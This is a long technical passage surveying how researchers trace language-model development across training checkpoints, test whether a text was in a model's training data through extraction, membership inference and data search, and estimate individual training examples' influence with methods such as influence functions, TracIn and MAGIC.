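Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more Pythia models in *PolyPythias* to measure how much depends on chance. They used nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. With the original models, this gave ten runs per size.

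The runs developed on similar schedules, with accuracy beginning to improve around step 1,000 regardless of the seed. The researchers also used statistics of the weights to divide each run into phases. At 160 million parameters, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every run. Part of this agreement comes from the spacing of the checkpoints, because two runs that change 900 steps apart can still show the change at the same checkpoint.

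Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with worse performance. Anyone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an unusual run and no way of knowing it was unusual. Even ordinary runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, so models can develop on the same schedule and still give different answers.

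Training with several seeds is particularly useful for testing claims about order. A circuit could easily appear one checkpoint before a capability in a single run by chance, but if the order were random, the circuit would come first in all ten of ten runs only about once in 1,000 tries. A run counts only if the two appear at different checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues did not search for circuits in each run, and they warn that early changes may be too consistent across seeds to reveal how circuits relate to phases. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training instead.

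The rise in the learning rate early in training is also a possible common cause. The models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not think that scheduled changes explained the timing. Runs with a longer or shorter rise would test this directly.

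### Whether the heads caused the improvement

Olsson and colleagues considered another common cause. The models may have learned at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

The researchers' strongest evidence came from removing attention heads. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The heads' contributions in such models essentially add up, so the effect of removing one is fairly easy to interpret. Removing a head was less informative in small models that also had feedforward networks between attention layers, because the parts could interact. The researchers had no head-removal results for the six larger models.

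"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational for large models. These ratings are fair and more cautious than the common summary that induction heads explain in-context learning.

Removing a head at a checkpoint shows what the model relies on at that point in training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) repeated one such test throughout the training of small transformers on an artificial task. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 percent, although those heads had helped reduce the loss earlier.

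But removing heads can't show what would have happened if they had never formed, since the model might have learned another method. This requires a change to training. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form by altering the keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide which earlier positions are relevant. They mixed each position's key with the one before it:

kⱼ ← s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

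Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "Dursley" now contains information about "Mrs", so a single layer can do what previously took two. As predicted, one-layer models developed in-context learning after this change, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

This is good evidence that the capability depends on something induction heads need. It doesn't show that the capability depends on the heads themselves, because mixed keys would help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighboring tokens. Blocking only the induction heads would be a more specific test.

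A later theoretical paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), found that in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Someone who can retrain ordinary language models could test whether the same rule holds in those models.

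Retraining experiments don't always require a full run. Biderman and colleagues retrained only the last 7 or 21 percent of some Pythia runs, after changing most masculine pronouns in the remaining data to feminine ones. The altered models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. This experiment measured how the data affected behavior, but researchers could measure its effect on a circuit in the same way. For structures that form early, they can save money by stopping the run early. A test of induction heads could stop at 10 billion tokens, about 3 percent of a Pythia run.

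### Following features with crosscoders

Researchers can recognize an induction head at any checkpoint by its behavior on random tokens. Features are harder to follow. If a researcher trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, a latent with no counterpart in an earlier checkpoint's autoencoder may be a feature the model has gained or just a difference between the autoencoders. Even two autoencoders trained on the same activations shared only 30 percent of their latents in Paulo and Belrose's test on Llama 3 8B.

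A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of latents for several checkpoints together. For two checkpoints with activations x₁ and x₂ on the same text, and leaving out constant terms, it computes

f = relu(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂)

x̂₁ = D₁f and x̂₂ = D₂f

Each latent has a single strength in f but a separate vector for each checkpoint, given by its columns in D₁ and D₂. If the vector is close to zero at the first checkpoint and has a substantial length at the second, the feature probably formed between them.

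In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models with about a billion parameters learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much each latent contributed to choosing the correct verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect. If a latent's effect is 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.3 at another, the checkpoints' shares are 25 and 75 percent.

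Pythia 1B's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. It then stayed about the same up to 286 billion, but the model's features kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans". By 286 billion, they included a preposition detector, with 99 percent of the detector's effect occurring at that checkpoint. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the model finished learning agreement at 4 billion tokens.

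The crosscoder included only three checkpoints, at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so the preposition feature could have formed at any time between the last two. Pythia has more than 130 other checkpoints in that interval. Comparing three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one A100 processor, so following a feature more closely is feasible. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that their gradient-based estimates don't guarantee causal effects. They trained each crosscoder on text from the model's own pretraining data or, for BLOOM, on similar text in the same languages.

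Other work finds a similar progression from simple to complex. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They found that most features begin to form around one point in training, with more complex patterns emerging later. A forum post, *sparse features through time*, reports the same tendency in Pythia 70M, based on matching latents across separate autoencoders. Crosscoders may therefore be the safer method, but not the only one that works.

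### What OLMo checkpoints add

OLMo models were trained on far more text than Pythia models, so they can show structures that form later. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B. It proposes that three abilities appear in order: copying a label that recurs in the prompt, withholding a label when none recurs, and retrieving the right label by its class.

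Copying was present at the first checkpoint of both models. At that checkpoint, removing 16 heads that detect duplicate tokens changed the 1B model's preference for the recurring label from +0.11 to −1.96, so the model already relied on them. But the first checkpoint was saved at 21 billion tokens, long after induction heads usually form.

When no label recurred, the 1B model still gave a label 60 percent of the time at 315 billion tokens and 13 percent of the time at 839 billion. Withholding therefore developed between those checkpoints, which are 524 billion tokens apart, about 250 times the gap between Pythia checkpoints. The 7B model mostly withheld labels from its first checkpoint, so only the 1B model provides evidence that copying precedes withholding. Only the 7B model learned retrieval, by 630 billion tokens. The three-part order therefore combines results from two models, each of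 which shows only part of the order in a single run.

Researchers can date early changes more precisely than this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a separate release of OLMo 2 1B with 37 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps up to about 76 billion tokens, which is about the same spacing as Pythia's.

OLMo also has checkpoints from after the main stage of pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how well probes could classify statements as true or false from OLMo 3's activations. For the 7B model, the error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.105 after midtraining. Midtraining used about 2 percent as many tokens as the main stage but reduced the error by 30 percent. Post-training lowered it further. These figures show when the information became easier to read, but they don't establish when the model began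 to use it.

Post-training checkpoints can be close together. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B Instruct every 60 steps up to step 360. A researcher could use them to see whether a feature changed early or late in that part of post-training.

Investigators have to check checkpoint files before relying on them. OLMo's step counter restarts at each training stage, as *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) notes, so "step 1,000" of OLMo 3 can mean three different checkpoints. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were exact duplicates of one another and excluded all 10 because nobody could tell which step was correct.

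### Final weights and base models as substitutes

Checkpoints can reveal roles that heads played during training but no longer play in the finished model. The name mover in layer 4 of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, for example, stopped copying names long before training ended, so an examination of the finished model would have missed its earlier role. Final weights do support some inferences about order. If an induction head depends on information from a head in an earlier layer, it can't have worked before something supplied that information. But a different head might have supplied it earlier in training.

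Comparing a base model with its chat version is useful because a feature found only in the chat version probably came from post-training. These two models may be all an examiner needs to test, for example, whether safety training produced a refusal feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) develops a crosscoder that can identify which features changed by comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning.

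The base and chat models are still only two checkpoints, with all of post-training between them. Comparing them can't show whether fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning or reinforcement learning made the difference, or when in pretraining a structure formed. An examiner also can't assume that the model changed steadily from one checkpoint to the other. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's internal state can change abruptly even when the additional training data come from similar sources. In OLMo 3, comparing the base and chat models would also have missed the improvement in the truth probe during midtraining, because the released base model had already gone through that stage.

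## Establishing whether a text was in the training data

A text can be in the training data without noticeably affecting the model's behavior. In the France example, the data might include an encyclopedia article on Paris, but the model would probably answer "Paris" without it because thousands of other pages contain the same fact. A text that is not in the data can still influence the model if other documents in the data quote or paraphrase it.

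An outsider can establish that a text was in the training data by searching a record of the data, or can infer it from the model. Inference works only if the text left a detectable trace, so finding no trace is poor evidence that the text was absent.

| Level | Evidence that a text was present | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only access | The model reproduces a long passage | Models reproduce only a small part of their training data |
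| Logit access | The model gives the text an unusually high probability | Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never saw them |
| Weight access | Both of the above, without a provider's filters | Different training data can produce the same weights |
| Full-run access | A search finds the text in the data | The record must be genuine |

### Long passages in a model's output

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models using only their text replies. They gave a model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent. These scores count only long, continuous stretches of matching text.

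Most experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less of the book. The books were chosen mainly from those that an earlier study had found heavily memorized in Llama 3.1 70B, so experiments on a typical book would probably recover even less. A model's failure to reproduce a book is therefore weak evidence that the book was absent from its training data.

Reproducing a long passage is much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to do so by luck. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) estimate this chance as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion continuations, that is one in a billion. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because only one continuation is plausible.

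This calculation rules out luck, but it doesn't identify the document the passage came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of the sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, while others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, only about 1 percent remained.

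Verbatim output is therefore good evidence that a passage was in the data in some form, but weaker evidence that a particular copy was. A model could learn one famous page of *Harry Potter* from quotations on fan sites, but it is much less likely to have learned three quarters of the book that way.

### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on a given text, usually by using the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. The null hypothesis is that the model was not trained on the text. In the simplest version, the tester computes the model's average loss on the text and flags the text as a member of the training set if the loss is below a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. The tester needs an interface that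 returns token probabilities for text the tester supplies, which recent closed models don't appear to offer.

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 candidate texts, 100 of which were in the training data, and a test that flags 5 percent of those 100 and 1 percent of the rest. The test will flag 5 texts that were in the data and 9 that weren't, so only 36 percent of the 14 flagged texts were in the data. Of the 986 texts it doesn't flag, 95, or 9.6 percent, were in the data, so a negative result barely changes the original estimate of 10 percent.

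Researchers often summarize such tests by their AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### From loss thresholds to reference models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluates five attacks on Pythia models. These models were trained on the training portion of the Pile, so texts from that portion are known members and texts from the test portion are known non-members. No attack reached an AUC above 0.6, except on code from GitHub.

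According to "Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?", one reason these tests do little better than chance is that language models see a huge amount of text, mostly just once. Another is that texts outside the training data often partly overlap with it. In Wikipedia articles from the test portion, an average of 32.5 percent of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. The paper attributes earlier, better results to comparing training texts with newer texts from outside the training data, which let a test succeed by detecting the difference in age.

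The tests might also have failed because they were weak. A loss of 2.42 means little unless the tester knows what loss to expect from a model that never saw the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a fixed collection of texts. For any text in the collection, they could compare the losses of models that had seen it with those of models that had not.

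Suppose the losses average 2.45 for models that saw the text and 2.50 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, a loss of 2.42 is about 3 times as likely for a model that saw the text as for one that did not. This factor of 3 is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and the method is called the likelihood ratio attack after it.

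Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained with the typical single pass through the data, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Repetition made detection easier. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes through half of the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well this test worked on a text and whether the text could be extracted, so one method may detect a text that the other misses.

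### A controlled test on OLMo 2

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic experiment by repeating the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data and held out the other. Ai2's own run used the same data in the same order apart from these insertions, so it showed how the model would have turned out without them.

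The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained once on the inserted document and had not been trained on either document before. Inserting a document raised the typical probability of its tokens by about 2 percent relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that a test with a 1 percent false-positive rate identified only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this share to 8.8 percent.

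These figures use Ai2's matching run as the reference model, and no real investigator would have that run. A run trained on exactly the same data mixture in a different order did almost as well, but anyone who had that mixture could search it for the text instead. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6 percent of members.

Some texts were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52 percent of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. It detected 79 percent of arXiv papers that the model was trained on eight times, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Timing also mattered, because documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

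Collections are easier to test than single documents, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had argued. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The test requires non-members from the same source as the collection. arXiv papers that were not in the training data also became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers, and this change was almost twice the effect of inserting a paper. An author who compared their papers with unrelated texts could mistake training on similar papers for training on their own, and testing more papers would not remove the error.

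### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. To support an accusation, a test needs a low false-positive rate, which they define as

P(the test flags the text | the model trained without the text)

This probability covers the models that training without that text could produce. Estimating it directly requires training the model repeatedly on the rest of its data, but outsiders don't know what that data is and couldn't afford the training. Hayes and colleagues could estimate it only because they had trained every model themselves.

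Testers therefore use substitutes, such as measuring how often the test flags texts published after the model's training cutoff. But those texts mention later events and may differ in style from earlier texts. Choosing texts from just before and after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the developer may have stopped collecting from that source much earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data.

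An author's unpublished drafts are not a fair comparison for the published text, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because Wikipedia and many other pages mention Harry Potter.

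The arXiv result from OLMo 2 supports their concern, since similar documents alone produced a large shift. But their argument is about proof, so a researcher looking for leads may still find a membership test useful if they can check the flagged texts another way.

Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. The first is a *canary*, a random string that a publisher hides in a page before anyone collects it. For example, a newspaper could pick one of 1,000 strings at random, publish it in a page's code and keep the others secret. If the model did not train on the page, the published string has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. Counting any rank in the top k as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of k/1,000. The method works because nobody is likely to quote or discuss a meaningless string. However, the publisher has to plan ahead and needs access to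 the model's probabilities.

The second exception is a watermark, a slight preference for words selected by a secret key. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the preference can be detected when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked, but one publisher would normally supply far less than 5 percent of the text in a large pretraining run.

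The third is the extraction of long passages. Completing a short passage is weaker evidence, since the retraining experiment suggests that a model may do so even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data.

### Traces in the weights and the tokenizer

With weight access, a tester can score any text. Some methods also fine-tune the model or alter its weights and watch how the loss changes, but Hayes and colleagues consider such weaker tests brittle. The basic limits remain, because a tester still needs to know how a model trained without the text would behave.

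The tokenizer can provide indirect evidence about the training data. Developers commonly build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a body of text, so the order of the merges reflects how common letter combinations were. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to investigate the mix of languages and sources in that text. If merges typical of Python code came early, for example, the text probably contained a lot of Python. But the method can't identify a particular document, and the tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) claims only that the two are often correlated.

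### Matching replies to training text with OLMoTrace

An investigator who has the training data can search it for the text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for replies from OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from every stage of training.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each position in the reply, the tool finds the longest stretch of text that appears word for word in the data. It then discards stretches that lie inside longer ones.

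The tool then favors stretches that are long or contain rare words. It multiplies the frequencies of each stretch's tokens and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the reply. A typical reply of 458 tokens would yield up to 23 stretches. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match the prompt and reply. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average.

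In one example, OLMo produced the statement that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training data. This establishes that the words were present, but not that any of the matching documents caused the reply, and the tool's developers warn against inferring causation from the matches. The model might have produced the same sentence without one of those documents, or learned the fact from pages that worded it differently.

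The tool can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name broke up a match, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first on passages longer than 15 tokens.

A complete search of the training data can provide strong evidence that a text is absent, which tests on the model can't. Before choosing their documents, Banaei and colleagues searched OLMo 2's data for overlaps of at least 40 words and had to remove 156 candidates that they had expected the model not to have seen. They acknowledge that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

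### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't run such a search on the leading closed models, but laws in the European Union and California require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most text. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data includes copyrighted material. Neither law requires developers to publish the training documents.

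Developers may voluntarily disclose very little about their training data. In the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 1 out of 20 on the indicators about data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It scored zero on the indicators for disclosing the size of its data, its main sources, and whether any third party had direct access to the data.

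A court case can give a few people direct access to training data. Under a 2024 protocol in a lawsuit by authors against OpenAI, the authors' representatives could inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. Such an inspection can establish whether a book was in the data, but confidentiality rules prevent other researchers from repeating the search.

None of these arrangements would let a researcher test a claim about what caused a behavior. In the France example, a public summary might confirm that the developer used Wikipedia, and a court's expert might count the encyclopedia articles and travel pages that mention Paris. But the counts wouldn't show which group influenced the model's answer more, because a thousand travel pages could matter less than ten encyclopedia articles. To find out, the researcher would also need the model and some way to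 estimate how its answer would change without those documents.

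## Measuring how much a training example mattered

The *influence* of a training example on a behavior is a counterfactual quantity, the change that would result from training without the example:

influence = average behavior after training without the example − average behavior after training with it

The behavior has to be a number, such as the model's loss on the answer "Paris". A positive influence then means the example helped, because leaving it out would raise the loss. The averages are over random seeds, since two runs on the same data produce different models.

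Averaging takes many training runs because single examples usually have small effects. Suppose removing an article raises the loss by 0.001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the article and 800 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.0005, half the effect.

An average over seeds describes what a training procedure tends to do. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that people often want to know about one particular model. Their "single-model" version of the question is how the same run would have ended without the example, with the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness held fixed. This fits the France claim better because that claim is about one model, but the article might have mattered more or less under another seed.

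### Two small cases

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − y)², and is trained on the numbers 0, 0 and 10. The total loss is lowest when θ is their mean, 3.33. Removing the 10 would lower θ to 0, so the 10 has an influence of −3.33 on θ. Removing one of the zeros would raise θ to 5, so each zero has an influence of +1.67. Removing both zeros would raise θ to 10, a change of 6.67, which is twice the sum of their separate influences.

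The mismatch can be much worse when examples duplicate each other. Suppose a fact appears in two documents and either one is enough to teach it. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has zero influence, but removing both keeps the model from learning the fact. A ranking by single-example influence would put these two documents level with unrelated ones. For the same reason, any single page probably has close to zero influence on the answer "Paris".

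Researchers can measure joint influence by removing groups of documents, but there are too many groups to try. Even 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs.

### Influence functions

Nobody can retrain a large model once per example, so researchers use the finished model to estimate the result. Koh and Liang brought the best-known method, influence functions, from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017. It starts by slightly reducing one example's weight in the training loss.

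Call the losses on the training examples L₁ to Lₙ. At the minimum of their sum, the gradients cancel out:

∇L₁(θ) + … + ∇Lₙ(θ) = 0

Now multiply the loss on example i by 1 − ε, where ε is small, so that the minimum moves by some amount Δ. At the new point, the original gradients add up to approximately HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. This sum has to equal the part of example i's gradient that is now missing:

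HΔ ≈ ε ∇Lᵢ(θ), so Δ ≈ ε H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

A behavior f changes by about ∇f(θ) · Δ. Setting ε to 1, for complete removal, gives

influence ≈ ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

For the numbers 0, 0 and 10, H is 3 and the gradient for the 10 is 3.33 − 10 = −6.67. The behavior is θ, so ∇f is 1 and the estimate is −6.67 / 3 = −2.22. Removing the 10 actually changes θ by −3.33. The estimate is off because it uses a rule for tiny changes to predict the effect of removing the number completely. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1 percent.

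Large networks cause more serious problems. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists assumptions that neural networks usually violate. The derivation requires the network to be at a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train one that far. The loss must also curve upward in every direction, or H may have no inverse. But in a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction.

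The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. With λ = 1, the estimate for the 10 would be −1.67 instead of −2.22.

H is also far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC treat each layer separately and build its part of H from two much smaller matrices. TRAK compresses the gradients by projecting them onto random directions. The simplest approach, gradient similarity, leaves H out and compares the two gradients.

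### TracIn, datamodels and MAGIC

Other methods use the training run itself. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is based on the update rule. A small step on a training example lowers the loss on a query by about the learning rate times the dot product of their two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints:

TracIn = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(query, θₜ) · ∇L(example, θₜ)

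Suppose the dot products at three checkpoints are 4, 1 and 0.01, with a constant learning rate of 0.1. The total is 0.501, of which the last checkpoint contributes 0.001. The model had already learned the fact by then, so a method that used only the final weights would miss nearly all of the effect. TracIn gives two identical documents the same positive score, even if removing either one alone would change nothing. This makes it better at finding both copies, but its scores don't estimate the effect of removing one document.

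*Datamodels* uses retraining instead of gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts the behavior based on which examples were present. The scores for duplicates depend on the size of the subsets. If each subset leaves out half the data, a copy matters only when the other is missing, which is half the time, so each copy scores 0.5. The scores then add up to 1, the correct joint effect. If each subset leaves out only 1 percent, each copy scores about 0.01. The method is too expensive for large models. At the price of Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight run, 100 retrainings would cost $275 million.

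For a single training run, MAGIC exactly computes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, without assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss or inverting H. It treats the whole run as one calculation, from the weight given to each example to the final behavior, and applies the chain rule backward through every step. This requires the batch and the state of the model and optimizer at each step, but the method can recompute states from a few saved ones instead of storing them all.

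One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one query and costs 3 to 5 times as much as training the model. For a run like Olmo 3's, that would be roughly $8 million to $14 million per query. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights have well-behaved effects, and many standard procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes get around this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't measure the influence of data used in those first steps.

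### Comparing estimates with actual retraining

Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the model and record the new loss on a query. After repeating this for many subsets, they calculate the rank correlation between the losses the method predicted and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

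Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier when they removed 1 percent of the data, while the best earlier methods scored 0.25. On Gemma 2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, whereas the other methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more data, because it is based on the assumption that effects grow in proportion to the change.

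*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC against 300 retrained models at each level of data removal. MAGIC scored 0.995 on a 92-million-parameter language model. On an image classifier, it scored 0.91 when 1 percent of the training data was removed and 0.78 when 5 percent was removed.

The method can also handle many queries with less computation. A single backward pass can measure a weighted combination of queries, so a few well-chosen combinations can provide estimates for all of them. For 500 queries to the language model, 50 passes gave a score of 0.39 and 100 passes gave 0.55. This is a large loss of accuracy, but the results are still better than those of the alternatives with the same amount of computation.

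These scores are good evidence that exact calculation works on small fine-tuning runs. They are much weaker evidence about pretraining, because all the language models started from pretrained weights and the researchers measured only the influence of the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues used 2,048 training examples. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* applied the underlying technique to models of up to 2 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the leading models.

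The score is also a poor test of how well a method handles duplicates. If a researcher removes a random 1 percent of the data, both copies of a document disappear in only about 1 subset in 10,000. A method could therefore miss every effect that appears only when both copies are removed and still score close to 1.

For language models more generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

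### What each method needs

| Method | Final weights | Checkpoints | Data order | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | No | No | No |
| TracIn | Only as the last checkpoint | Yes, with learning rates | No | No |
| Datamodels | No | No | No | Many runs on random subsets |
| MAGIC | Yes | Every training state, saved or recomputed | Yes | Replays the original run for each query |
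| Further training | Yes | No | No | Short runs from the final weights |

All five methods also need the training examples, so weight access is not enough, even for influence functions. Someone with an open-weight model can compute a score for any text, but the score can measure the text's contribution only if the model trained on it.

### When only the final model is available

The last row of the table comes from Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They distinguish investigators who can rerun the training algorithm, those who have checkpoints, and those who have only the final model. The paper assumes that all three have the training data. Investigators with only the final model can't retrain it without a given example, so Wei and colleagues propose a different standard for judging attribution methods.

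The investigator continues training the finished model on all the data, then starts again from the same finished model and trains without the example. The score is the difference between the two results, averaged over seeds. The first result must be subtracted because a model that has not reached a minimum would change with further training even with the example included.

This measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how much the example contributed to it. For the mean of 0, 0 and 10, the two are the same if training continues long enough on only the zeros, because θ eventually falls to 0. But suppose a language model learned an obscure fact from a single page. Training briefly without that page might leave the fact intact, because nothing in the other data contradicts it. The page would then have a low sensitivity score even though it was the model's only source for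 the fact.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the training examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

Wei and colleagues tested how well eight gradient-based methods matched the effects of further training, averaged over 100 seeds. Simple gradient similarity often matched well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched as well as gradient similarity did at its best. Both did considerably worse on an image classifier and on BERT than on small networks trained on tabular data. They acknowledge that the methods may not resemble further training at all in those two cases. An outsider with only the data and final weights can therefore make only an imperfect estimate of the model's sensitivity to a training example, which is itself a substitute for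 the example's contribution.

Some methods train the model further. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of a model to make a given output more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) considers replacing the trained model with an earlier public checkpoint, or even a network with random weights. The replacement's gradients may still be informative, but using them departs even further from the assumption that training has reached a minimum.

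### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They checked their estimates against a substitute objective designed to be closer to what influence functions compute, rather than against retraining. Because the results varied considerably with model size, they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model behind the assistant whose replies they studied.

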